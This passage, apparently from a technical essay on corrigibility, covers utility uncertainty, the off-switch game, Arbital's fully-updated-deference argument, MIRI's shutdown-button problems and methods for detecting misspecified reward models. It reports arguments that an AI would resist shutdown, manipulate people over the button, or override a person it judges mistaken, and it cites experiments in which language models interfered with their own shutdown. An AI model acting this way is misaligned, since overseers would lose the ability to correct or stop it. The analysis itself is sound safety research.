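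The AI can't predict which function it will settle on, or it would already favour that one. But it can predict that once it has settled on one, it will want to act without interference, so Arbital argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI will resist shutdown as if it had already finished learning. This conclusion applies less to the rest of the AI's behaviour, because until it has learned more, it still has good reason to observe, ask questions and avoid irreversible actions.

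A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn anything more by watching people. Arbital argues that this belief would undermine the case for shutting down. The AI defers because it expects people to act differently depending on which function is right, which makes their behaviour evidence about the function. If people would do the same thing whichever function was right, and that worked well under all of them, the AI could probably find something that worked even better.

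### Where the learning can end

Arbital uses T for the utility function that the AI ends up with and V for what people really want. According to the argument, the AI will stop deferring once it reaches T, but how much harm this does depends on how T compares with V.

If the robot has learned the true reward, Ruth may be better off if it refuses to shut down. Suppose it knows she wants quiet, and she reaches for the switch because she wrongly expects the robot to tip the cutlery into the sink. By her own standards, the evening goes better if the robot ignores her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, calls such a system an aligned Sovereign and distinguishes it from a corrigible one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result, that neither corrigibility nor net benefit to people implies the other.

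If the robot has settled on a wrong reward, its refusal to defer prevents the human from correcting the mistake. The robot that became certain of "wants quick" is an example, because under its own model it had nothing left to learn.

The robot may also remain uncertain but expect no further useful information. Arbital points out that it then behaves as if it had one fixed utility function, the probability-weighted average of the remaining ones. A robot stuck at even odds on *care* and *speed*, for example, would go on using the padded rack and would see no benefit in asking.

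More information might still exist in this case. In an exchange published on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky says that an AI stops exploring when it would lose more by obtaining information than the information is worth to it. A penalty for asking can therefore make a robot act without an answer, as in the crystal example. A robot that expected to learn something, without penalty, from Ruth's use of the off switch would not have learned all it could.

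Ruth can't tell these cases apart by whether the robot resists shutdown, because it may resist in all of them. A robot with the wrong reward may be just as confident as one with the right reward.

### Why protests may not help

Ruth could protest, but the robot interprets her protests using the same model that led it astray. Gleave's example of the robot that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream shows how this works. Suppose that Ruth loves chocolate but has bought vanilla for years because the corner shop sold nothing else. The robot didn't know this and took her purchases as free choices. It now considers three possibilities:

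- She loves vanilla and says so (98%).
- She loves vanilla but is embarrassed to admit it (1.99%).
- She loves chocolate (0.01%).

It expects her to ask for chocolate 5% of the time in the first case and 95% in the other two. Ruth now asks for chocolate again and again.

| Requests for chocolate | Loves vanilla and says so | Loves vanilla, embarrassed | Loves chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.99% | 0.01% |
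| 1 | 72% | 28% | 0.14% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 0.44% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Her requests quickly convince the robot that she isn't an honest lover of vanilla. But embarrassment and a love of chocolate predict the same requests, so the odds between them stay at 199 to 1 and the robot keeps serving vanilla. It never learns what she wants, even though its hypotheses include the true one and it updates correctly on every request.

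The robot could learn which explanation is right if the two made different predictions somewhere, for example about what Ruth eats when she thinks nobody is watching. But a human model that allows for enough kinds of embarrassment could explain what she eats then too. If the robot had left "loves chocolate" out of Θ, no behaviour could lead it to that conclusion.

### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

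Stuart Russell leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began. An Astral Codex Ten post featuring his exchange with Yudkowsky illustrates MIRI's objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour, so it has some reason to let people switch it off and pursue their own plans, which would probably involve that colour. But it could ask what the colour is, learn that it is red, dispose of everyone who objects, and make red paperclips.

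Russell answers that the AI would apply the off-switch game's reasoning to the act of learning. The sixth policy amounts to "do nothing, keep observing". If the AI isn't sure that people will allow this, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it will announce the action and let them switch it off. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

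His answer works if the robot thinks that Ruth is rational and knows what it would do if she left it on. She would then switch it off only if leaving it on was worse, so the robot would have no reason to resist. But in Arbital's example, staying on and learning is better than shutdown under every function the AI considers (0.9 versus 0.6 in the illustrative numbers). A rational person would therefore never press the button. When the programmers reach for it, the AI has to conclude that they have made a mistake, or that they object only to its pursuit of U₁. If the AI also considered the hypothesis that its continued operation was itself harmful, it would have a third explanation, and seeing them reach for the button would make that hypothesis more likely.

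Russell objects to the example, saying that an AI could become certain of such a bad utility function only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in one of three colours. He expects a robot to begin with a weak prior and converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission as it learns. In effect, he accepts that a robot would rather learn than stay ignorant, but denies that a sensible design would end up with a disastrous T.

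Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can write such a design. He argues that if an AI used any rule people currently know how to state, and updated until more evidence wasn't worth collecting, its average utility function would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. This could happen even if the AI was still uncertain. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct.

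Russell also argues that a small omission need not matter. If the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, so that maximising it gives people at least 99.9% of the possible utility, the result is probably still far better than they could achieve without help. This is right by definition, because he measures the difference by its effect on the outcome. Designers can more easily check how well a reward predicts people's judgements, but a reward that predicts them well may not lead to a good outcome. Tien and colleagues' spinning robot arm, for example, had learned a reward that did very well by this measure.

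Russell and Yudkowsky agree more about whether learning values is progress over writing them down. One objection is that assistance games only move the problem up a level. Russell replies that writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct is better than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. He denies only that having such a rule makes an AI easier to shut down. He argues that people don't need to correct an AI whose rule is perfect, and that an AI won't let them fix an error in its rule.

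### Whether the loss of deference matters

Some supporters of utility uncertainty accept that the robot will stop deferring but don't see this as a separate problem. They argue that the robot's refusal to shut down helps the person if it is right that shutdown would be worse for her. If it is wrong, it must have a false belief, perhaps because the prior excluded the truth, the code contained an error, or the training rewarded effective action more than accurate belief. On this view, designers should work on those causes rather than on deference itself.

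This diagnosis is sound, but it also explains why critics find the argument important. They want a robot to accept correction because they expect its prior to be wrong or the available evidence to be insufficient to identify human values. An off switch that works only when the robot has learned the right values doesn't protect against either problem. The argument therefore shows that a robot that starts out uncertain still needs a learning method that gives the right answer in the long run. It doesn't show that a robot can't learn what people want.

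A robot may be far from having learned all it can. While it still has a lot to learn, its uncertainty can prevent mistakes that come from ignorance, and for a while, models of human behaviour could improve as quickly as machines' capabilities. Even a temporary solution could let people use more capable systems safely and gain time for further research. The robot might also learn early that people want to be able to correct it, which is probably easier to learn than everything else they value. If a designer already had a prior good enough to learn human preferences, updating that prior outside a powerful agent first might be safer, because people could inspect the results before any agent acted on them.

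A more radical reply is that no rational agent should be expected to defer permanently. A competent Bayesian should keep listening to people who object only when something is really wrong, but if people keep changing their instructions without good reason, it will eventually conclude that they are confused or not telling the truth. On this view, even a robot whose beliefs have settled should suspect that a hypothesis is missing and invent new ones after about 30 bits of surprising evidence, roughly the amount provided by an event with a probability of one in a billion.

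The ice cream robot shows two gaps in this reply. First, a Bayesian with a fixed Θ doesn't invent hypotheses, however surprised it is, so the designer would have to add that ability. Second, Ruth's protests may not surprise the robot much. It gave a total probability of 2% to the two hypotheses that predict her requests, so it can accumulate at most log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits, more surprise than a robot that considered only those two. Once it has decided that she is embarrassed, it expects her requests.

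### MIRI's later restatement

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the shutdown problem as one example of a broader problem in learning preferences. When someone presses the button, the AI should accept the press as one more piece of information about what it ought to want. The problem is to design an AI that does this without removing the machinery that adjusts its preferences or manipulating people into giving it preferences that are easy to satisfy. A third failure, which is fully updated deference again, would be for the AI to work out where its learning will lead, go straight there, and ignore the "frantically waving humans" who are trying to tell it that the learning process went wrong.

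MIRI also explains why switching between two utility functions is harder than it looks. Suppose an AI follows U₁ until someone presses a button, then follows U₂, which rewards shutting down cleanly. If the AI expects 10 from U₁ and 8 from U₂, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. A designer could rescale the functions so that the AI expects 10 from both, but if a setback then lowers what it expects from U₁ to 5, it has a reason to frighten people into pressing the button.

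*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces this material, and several commenters question its assumptions. One argues that expected utility theory describes neither people nor language models well, partly because it ignores the resources that computation requires. Another replies that it is still the best available theory of rational agents. Commenters also disagree about experiments in which language models interfered with their own shutdown. One cites an investigation that found the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. A member of Palisade Research, which ran the experiments, answers that some models still interfered after being told explicitly which instruction took priority.

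These experiments don't test the argument about fully updated deference. A language model may resist shutdown for many reasons, and the experiments don't show that the models had learned all they could about someone's preferences and then decided that her instructions no longer mattered.

### Preferences that leave options unranked

The argument assumes that there is a true utility function to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values can't be measured on one scale. If he is right, a robot that is unsure which utility function a person has will never find the right one, because she doesn't have one and every hypothesis in Θ is wrong.

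In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) try to build this possibility into the assistance game. They start from the result that if the person sometimes errs, deferring is never the best option for a robot that is certain about the reward.

This depends only on the robot's own beliefs, so it applies whether T is right or wrong. If the person never errs, the robot is indifferent between deferring and taking the better option itself, but any penalty for asking makes it prefer to take that option without asking.

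Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that kept some measure of uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they used fairly crude approximations to Bayes' rule.

A person can look error-prone without making any mistakes. Suppose Ruth values both speed and quiet but has no fixed trade-off between them. One way of clearing up scores 3 units higher than another on speed but 2 units lower on quiet. If the robot forces her to choose, she settles on a weight for speed that varies from evening to evening, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She chooses the faster way whenever the weight is above 0.4, which happens about 84% of the time. A robot that thinks she has a single utility function will treat the other 16% of her choices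 as errors, and if it is certain of that function, it will stop deferring to her.

The proposed remedy is to let Ruth say that she can't compare the two. The robot then learns separate utilities for speed and quiet, and treats one option as better only if it has higher utility on both (the paper also considers another rule). Economists call such preferences incomplete. With this change, a robot with no uncertainty again has no reason to overrule a rational person.

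With this change, the robot has more to learn, and it takes no action when it can't choose between options that are each better on one measure. The result also doesn't guarantee deference. It shows only that no other option is better. The paper proves that deferring is still a worse option if the person makes real errors and the robot is certain of her utilities. Allowing for incomplete preferences therefore corrects one way of misreading Ruth but doesn't solve the problem of fully updated deference.

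### Putting shutdown first

For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues instead give the robot a bonus, γ, on top of its task reward, for obeying the person's command to shut down or stay on. The bonus must be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If disobeying gains 6 per task, a bonus of 100 is enough for 16 tasks but not for 17. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the robot could no longer compare one task with another.

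Their solution is a lexicographic utility. The robot first compares options by whether they obey the shutdown command, and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of task reward can outweigh disobedience. They prove that this ordering makes the robot comply with the command in both cases while leaving its preferences between tasks unchanged.

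The ordering avoids Arbital's argument because the robot's obedience no longer depends on uncertainty. Even a robot that was certain of a wrong T would shut down when told to. But the ordering gives up the original attraction of assistance games, which was that deference was supposed to follow from the robot's goal of helping. Benavoli and colleagues think a robot would have trouble learning this priority from preference data, so they suggest designers build it in, but they leave open how to do so.

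Strict priorities also cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a literal rule against killing might stop a robot from ever driving, since every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as they do for an autopilot handing over to a pilot. But a robot that maximised its chance of obeying a shutdown command would give up any amount of useful work for a tiny increase in that chance.

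A more serious limitation is that the proof takes the command as given. It also treats the value of the task as independent of whether the robot is on, but a real robot can't clear the table once it is off. Before Ruth has said anything, such a robot could expect to satisfy the shutdown rule whatever she commands, so its choice would depend on the task, and it would have a reason to stop her from ordering a shutdown. MIRI found the same problem with switching between two utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they don't analyse decisions over time, and that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

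Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button, even when they lose something by doing so. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why incomplete preferences might help. People want the agent to turn down chances to spend resources on either getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed. An indifferent agent would start to favor one outcome if someone added a small reward to it, but an agent that can't compare the two outcomes could still refuse both offers.

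According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Thornley has proposed an agent of this kind, whose preferences are neutral between shorter and longer lives. It would not need to be uncertain about its objective, so learning everything about that objective would not by itself give it a reason to resist shutdown. In this proposal, the agent's own preferences about shutdown are incomplete, whereas Benavoli and colleagues use incompleteness to describe what people want.

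## Detecting that no hypothesis fits, and adding what is missing

A robot can be certain of a reward that predicts the person badly, and its records may already show the mismatch. The posterior doesn't reflect this, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. If every hypothesis in Θ had given Ruth's last choice a tenth of the probability it did, the posterior would be the same. The robot needs a separate calculation to find out whether any hypothesis predicts her well.

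### Checking predictions against the record

In a predictive check, the robot works out what its record should look like if a hypothesis were true, and compares that with the real record. For example, if Ruth wants quiet, she clears up in way A on 55% of evenings. A robot certain of "wants quick" expects A on 73.1% of evenings, or about 731 in 1,000. Chance alone would make that number vary with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.731 × 0.269), about 14. The real record has about 550, which is 13 standard deviations too few. The prediction from "wants tidy" is off by 20 standard deviations.

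| Days watched | Evenings with A if she wants quick | Average in the record | Gap in standard errors | Robots already 95% sure of "wants quick" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.9 | 16.5 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 100 | 73.1 | 55 | 4.1 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 731 | 550 | 12.9 | 99.9% |

After a month, half of the robots are certain, but the typical gap is still small enough to be due to chance. By day 100, chance no longer plausibly explains it. A robot that ran the check regularly would often be wrongly certain for some weeks before it noticed the problem. The burn-in test of ten orders would never reveal it.

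The result depends on what the robot compares. If A were quieter on 73% of days, "wants quick" would predict the number of evenings with A almost perfectly, and the robot would pick the noisier way on the other 27% of days without any warning. A failed check also doesn't identify the cause, which could be a missing goal, a wrong β or an option that Ruth didn't really have.

### Situational confidence

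*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* describes the same problem in a robot arm. A person pushes the arm because she wants it further from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

The usual robot has a fixed β. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot infer β together with θ. It keeps a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of the two and updates them all after each choice c:

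b′(θ, β) = P(c | θ, β) · b(θ, β) / Σ P(c | θ′, β′) · b(θ′, β′), summing over every θ′ and β′

If some θ explains the person's behaviour well, the probability moves to that θ and a high β. If no θ does, the probability moves to low values of β under every θ, because a low β means nearly random behaviour, which makes choices that θ doesn't explain more probable. Bobu and colleagues call the inferred β the robot's situational confidence.

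A low β weakens learning automatically. In Ruth's kitchen, each choice changes the log-odds by β, so the robot's belief about θ hardly changes when β is 0.1 and doesn't change at all when β is 0.

Because the Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β and θ, an inferred β is meaningful only if the weights in θ have a fixed overall size. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors of length 1. The robot can then signal that no hypothesis fits when the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ. They suggest that it then either stop and ask for clarification or dismiss the correction and carry on, depending on the task.

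### Estimating confidence from a push

The joint update is too slow for a robot that has to react while someone is pushing it, so Bobu and colleagues approximate it by estimating how efficient the push was.

1. The robot bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the push and calculates the feature values of the result, such as its distance from the table.
2. It finds the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same feature values.
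3. It compares the real push, u, with u*:

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for an arm with seven joints) and λ is the weight the person is assumed to put on her own effort. Suppose λ = 1 and she pushes with a strength of 2. If a push of 1.9 would have changed the known features just as much, β̂ is about 9, and she probably meant to change them. If a push of 0.5 would have been enough, β̂ is about 0.9, and most of her effort went into something the robot has no feature for.

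The robot still has to decide which values of β̂ count as low. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whose aims they knew, and recorded how β̂ was distributed when the robot had the relevant feature and when it lacked it. From these two distributions, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a new push is about something the robot can represent. The robot then updates its weights. For rewards (the paper uses costs, which reverse the sign), the rule is

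new weights = old weights + α · q · (features after the push − features before)

The learning rate is α, and q lies between 0 and 1. The value of q depends on the probability that the robot can represent what the person wants, and on how well the robot's weights account for the change in features. An ordinary learner always sets q to 1. If the robot is sure that it can't represent what the person wants, q is 0 and the push doesn't change the weights.

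### What the robot-arm experiments found

Bobu and colleagues first tested the full joint update on demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had features for movement efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

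| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | After one highlighted demonstration | After all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Right feature, β near 100 | Right feature, β near 1 |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear favourite, low β | No clear favourite, β lower still |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some looked like avoiding the laptop, with high β | Low β, slight lean towards the laptop |
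| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several hypotheses, no clear peak | Right feature, fairly high β |

The first two rows are the intended results. Ten of the twelve laptop demonstrations gave high confidence in the right feature, and the other two, which came too close to the laptop, lowered the confidence for the group. In the third row, some people's paths avoided their bodies but also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot confidently learned the wrong lesson from them. The fourth row is the opposite error. The best trajectory by the robot's formula drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations seemed to fit poorly with a goal the robot knew about.

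Another twelve people each gave the moving arm a single push to change its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The robot didn't learn from these pushes, so the researchers could calculate afterwards what β̂ would have been with different sets of features. β̂ was significantly higher when the set included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature also noticeably changed the values of the known features, so an ordinary learner would have learned something false from them.

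The user study then compared learning with a fixed β to learning with an estimated β. Twelve people from a university campus, ten of them with a technical background, used both methods in random order without knowing how they worked. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the correct trajectory beforehand so that everyone taught the same thing.

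Regret was the difference in feature values between the robot's trajectory and the correct one. When the feature was missing, regret was significantly lower with an estimated β (p = 0.001), and the weights changed less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.16). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but their reports of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

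This is decent evidence that the method prevents some false lessons. It is weaker evidence that nothing is lost when the model is right, since a study of twelve people could easily miss a moderate difference. The 2018 and 2020 papers also report the same push experiments, so these count only once. The biggest doubt concerns the calibration, because the researchers knew which features the robot lacked and had labelled examples of people making corrections about those features. A designer who doesn't know what is missing can't collect such examples, and pushes about an unforeseen feature may look different from the ones used for calibration.

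### When a missing goal looks like noise

If Ruth wants quiet, situational confidence would change what the robot believes about her but wouldn't reveal her goal. With β = ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, "wants quick" predicts A on exactly 55% of evenings. The gap of 13 standard errors disappears, and the hypothesis that Ruth wants the job done quickly but is careless about it now fits.

The lower β makes the robot much less certain. If it starts with equal probability on the two goals and on the nine values of β from the arm experiments, its odds on "wants quick" after 550 evenings with A and 450 with B are about 116 to 1, compared with e^100 to 1 when β was fixed at 1. But the odds still grow with more evidence, reaching about 9,500 to 1 after 2,000 evenings in the same proportions.

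Bobu and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. A robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for slight noise, and a larger Θ raises the risk because it is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that fits. They also note that the method can't distinguish a missing reward from a wrong model of how people choose. They propose collecting more data, especially more varied data. Variety matters because the careless-Ruth and quiet-Ruth hypotheses would still predict how often Ruth picks A equally well after a thousand more ordinary evenings.

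Evenings with a different time saving could distinguish the careless Ruth from the quiet Ruth. If A would save ten times as much time as usual, the careless Ruth should pick it 88% of the time, while the quiet Ruth would still pick it only when it was quieter.

The robot can also look for a pattern in the record it already has. If Ruth is merely careless, her choices shouldn't depend on anything except speed. Suppose there are steel pans to wash on half of all days, and the robot notes which days those are. A is quieter on 80% of the days with pans and 30% of the days without. After 100 evenings, Ruth will have picked A on about 40 of the 50 days with pans and 15 of the 50 without. If her choices had nothing to do with pans, a difference that large would be about five standard errors from zero.

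The robot can find this pattern without knowing about noise, but only if it has recorded something related to noise. It must also allow for coincidences. If it tries 100 irrelevant features and accepts any difference of two standard errors, about five of them will pass. A difference of five standard errors would pass a much stricter threshold.

Merker and colleagues look for noise in each feature separately by giving each its own β, which represents how carefully the person attended to that feature. A low β suggests that the person neglected one aspect of the task, such as distance from the laptop, and not that everything they did was unreliable. The robot then states its inferred preferences in words so that the person can correct them.

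### Teaching the robot a new feature

Once the robot suspects that a feature is missing, someone has to supply it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot ask the person for feature traces if its estimated situational confidence, β̂, falls below a threshold after she pushes it. To teach it to keep away from a laptop, she places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

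She never has to put a number on closeness. The robot assumes only that the feature decreases along each trace, so a trace with 30 recorded positions gives it 435 comparisons between an earlier position and a later one. It trains a small neural network φ on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The training also drives the starts of all traces towards one value and the ends towards another. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and adjusts that weight using the earlier push it couldn't explain.

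In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a person familiar with the method taught a real robot arm six features. The researchers report that four traces were enough for height above the table or distance from a laptop, while a feature about passing between two objects needed more. The robot had difficulty training on positions and orientations together because the two were correlated in the data, so the researchers gave it only one or the other.

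The 2020 paper also compared the traces with full demonstrations, from which a neural network had to learn the missing part of the reward by itself. In all three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The rewards it learned from traces were closer to the true ones regardless of the amount of data, even though demonstrations contained more positions on average (61, against 39 for traces).

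Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were less accurate than an expert's but far better than random ones. Rewards built on them were still more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues point out that someone correcting a robot may know the feature only implicitly, and that something as abstract as comfort may be hard to demonstrate. The experiments tested how well people could teach features but did not measure how reliably the robot detected that one was missing.

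Traces can also teach the wrong feature, as they did when a cup stood beside the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* proposes that the robot repeat the same movement while the person rearranges the scene. If she moves only the laptop, nothing else can explain the change. With such edits, one of the models tested learned a feature close to the true one, while others marked far too wide an area as dangerous. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so how other people would use the method is still unknown.

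The new feature must depend on something the robot can sense. In the arm experiments, the network received the positions of the joints and objects or the orientation of the hand. If the robot had no microphone, Ruth could guide it through any number of traces from loud to quiet, and it could at best learn where and how she moved it.

### Describing the feature in words

Ruth might find it easier to say "You'll wake the baby." *QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections with spoken explanations because people can make the same correction for different reasons. A passenger who slows a car near roadworks may be worried about the workers, obeying what she thinks is the speed limit, or just being cautious. The correction shows that she wants the car to go slower, and what she says can explain why.

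*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to turn such remarks into features. FLEX can make up to three kinds of edit after each remark. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", for example, it can add a feature for distance from the laptop and write the code that computes it, broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove a feature for a bowl that no longer matters. The person's demonstrations then determine the weights. The person has to notice the fault, describe it and show the robot what to do.

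In small simulated grids, trajectories were scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A competing method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the robot was just missing a feature, but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden an existing one. The paper also reports that FLEX achieved consistently higher reward than the other methods on simulated tasks with a robot arm and in a study with spoken corrections from real people.

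Removing features keeps the reward simple enough to learn from a few demonstrations, but it can also recreate the original problem. The language model judges whether each feature is still relevant from a description of the task and the person's latest remark. If Ruth complains about noise and the model removes the feature for breakages, the robot has traded one missing feature for another. The model also decides whether the existing features already cover her complaint. If it wrongly decides that "tidy" covers noise, it adds nothing. (Language models can propose whole goals as well as features, which raises further questions about coverage.)

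### Testing the addition

A robot that has kept its records can use them to evaluate a new hypothesis. Suppose it adds "wants quiet" after 1,000 evenings, with a prior of one in a million and β = 1, and knows which way was quieter each time. On evenings when Ruth picked A, "wants quiet" and "wants quick" both gave her choice a probability of 0.73, so the odds between them don't change. On the 450 evenings when she picked B, "wants quiet" gave her choice a probability of 0.73 and "wants quick" gave it 0.27, which adds 1 to the log-odds in favor of "wants quiet" each time. About 31 typical evenings are enough to overcome the tiny prior. A robot that had stored only its final belief would have to observe her again.

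But a good fit to old records is weak evidence for a feature that someone chose because it fitted them. A feature that listed what Ruth did on each of those evenings would fit just as well and predict nothing about tomorrow. So the robot should set some evenings aside before it looks for a new feature, then check the feature's predictions on them.

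## Acting and updating cautiously under a possibly wrong model

A designer who can't tell what is missing from Θ can still change how the robot uses the hypotheses it has. The robot can learn more slowly, so it stays unsure longer, or it can avoid plans that would turn out badly under some of the rewards it considers.

### Counting each observation for less

A tempered posterior raises the probability of each observation to a power η, between 0 and 1, before combining it with the prior:

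P(θ | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(c₁ | θ)^η · … · P(cₙ | θ)^η

The symbol ∝ means the robot then divides by the total so the probabilities add up to one. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the robot never learns. Each observation changes the log-odds by η times the amount Bayes' rule would.

With η = 0.1, the robot inferring whether Ruth wants quick or tidy adds 0.1 to its log-odds for every A and subtracts 0.1 for every B. Its average drift towards "wants quick" falls from 0.1 to 0.01 a day. If it starts at even odds, its log-odds are always a tenth of an ordinary robot's, so the two robots favour the same hypothesis every evening and differ only in how sure they are. The table gives the share of robots that would be at least 95% sure of each hypothesis.

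| Days watched | η = 1: sure of quick | η = 1: sure of tidy | η = 0.1: sure of quick | η = 0.1: sure of tidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 14% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 100 | 76% | 10% | 3% | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 99% | Almost 0 |

The delay gives a predictive check time to work. By day 100, the typical gap between what "wants quick" predicts and what Ruth did is about four standard errors, and hardly any of the tempered robots are certain yet. But tempering also slows learning when the model is right. A robot that starts at 1% on *care* would need about 100 trips instead of ten to reach even odds.

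Tempering doesn't help if the robot acts on whichever hypothesis is more probable, even by a small margin. In the version where the robot starts the clearing up and Ruth corrects it only half the time, a tempered robot makes the same choices as an ordinary one, so it is just as likely to end up certain of "wants tidy".

For a fixed, finite Θ, the choice of a fixed η above zero doesn't change where the robot ends up, because η only multiplies the drift by a positive number. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the posterior has concentrated, all values of η within a fixed positive range give almost equally good predictions, whether or not the model is correct. Tempering can improve predictions from small samples, but it can't repair a model whose best hypothesis is badly calibrated.

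### Grünwald's case for tempering

The statistician Peter Grünwald recommends tempering for a different failure, in which the posterior doesn't settle on the best-fitting hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to simulated points. About half the points lay exactly at (0, 0), and the rest were scattered around a flat line at height zero. The model wrongly assumed the same scatter everywhere, but it included the flat line, which was the best hypothesis available and had substantial prior probability. Even so, as the data accumulated, the ordinary posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves and predicted poorly.

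This can happen because a mixture of bad hypotheses may give the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis does. Bayes' rule then gives the mixture more weight, even if every curve in it is far from the truth. Berk's theorem rules this out for a finite Θ under the conditions given earlier, but the theorems for richer hypothesis spaces need stronger conditions, which a designer may not be able to verify.

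Grünwald's method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it goes through the observations in order and calculates

Σ E[−ln P(cᵢ | θ)], summing over i = 1 to n

where the expectation is over a θ drawn from the tempered posterior based on the earlier observations. It then picks the η with the smallest total. Scoring one hypothesis at a time removes the advantage of the mixture. With 100 points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. In the experiments where the model was correct, it did hardly worse than ordinary Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that they don't know how often real data cause this failure.

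SafeBayes wouldn't slow the quick-or-tidy robot's updating. At even odds, a hypothesis drawn at random has an average loss of 0.81 per evening, while "wants quick" has a loss of 0.76. By this measure the robot should become certain as soon as possible, so SafeBayes would on average favour η = 1. A designer who wants this robot to stay unsure has to set η by hand.

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, say that how to choose the power in practice is still an open question. They prove some guarantees that hold even when the power depends arbitrarily on the data.

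One can also let η shrink as the record grows. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, update on the data having been close to what was observed, instead of on the exact data, and show that tempering can approximate this. McLatchie and colleagues note that such coarsened posteriors never concentrate, by design. Suppose η = 20/(20 + n), so the record never counts as more than 20 observations. The log-odds of "wants quick" then settle at 20 × 0.1, or 2, and the robot stays about 88% sure however long it watches. If Ruth had wanted quick and chosen with β = 1, they would have settled at 20 × 0.46, or 9.2, which is over 99.9%. The cap leaves much more doubt where the model fits badly. But it also prevents a true hypothesis from overcoming a very small prior, since one that started at one in a million could never rise much above 1%.

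### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Keeping some doubt helps only if the robot's plans take it into account. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider an engineer who writes down a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, and prefers the robot to keep off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. The robot treats what she wrote as evidence about what she meant:

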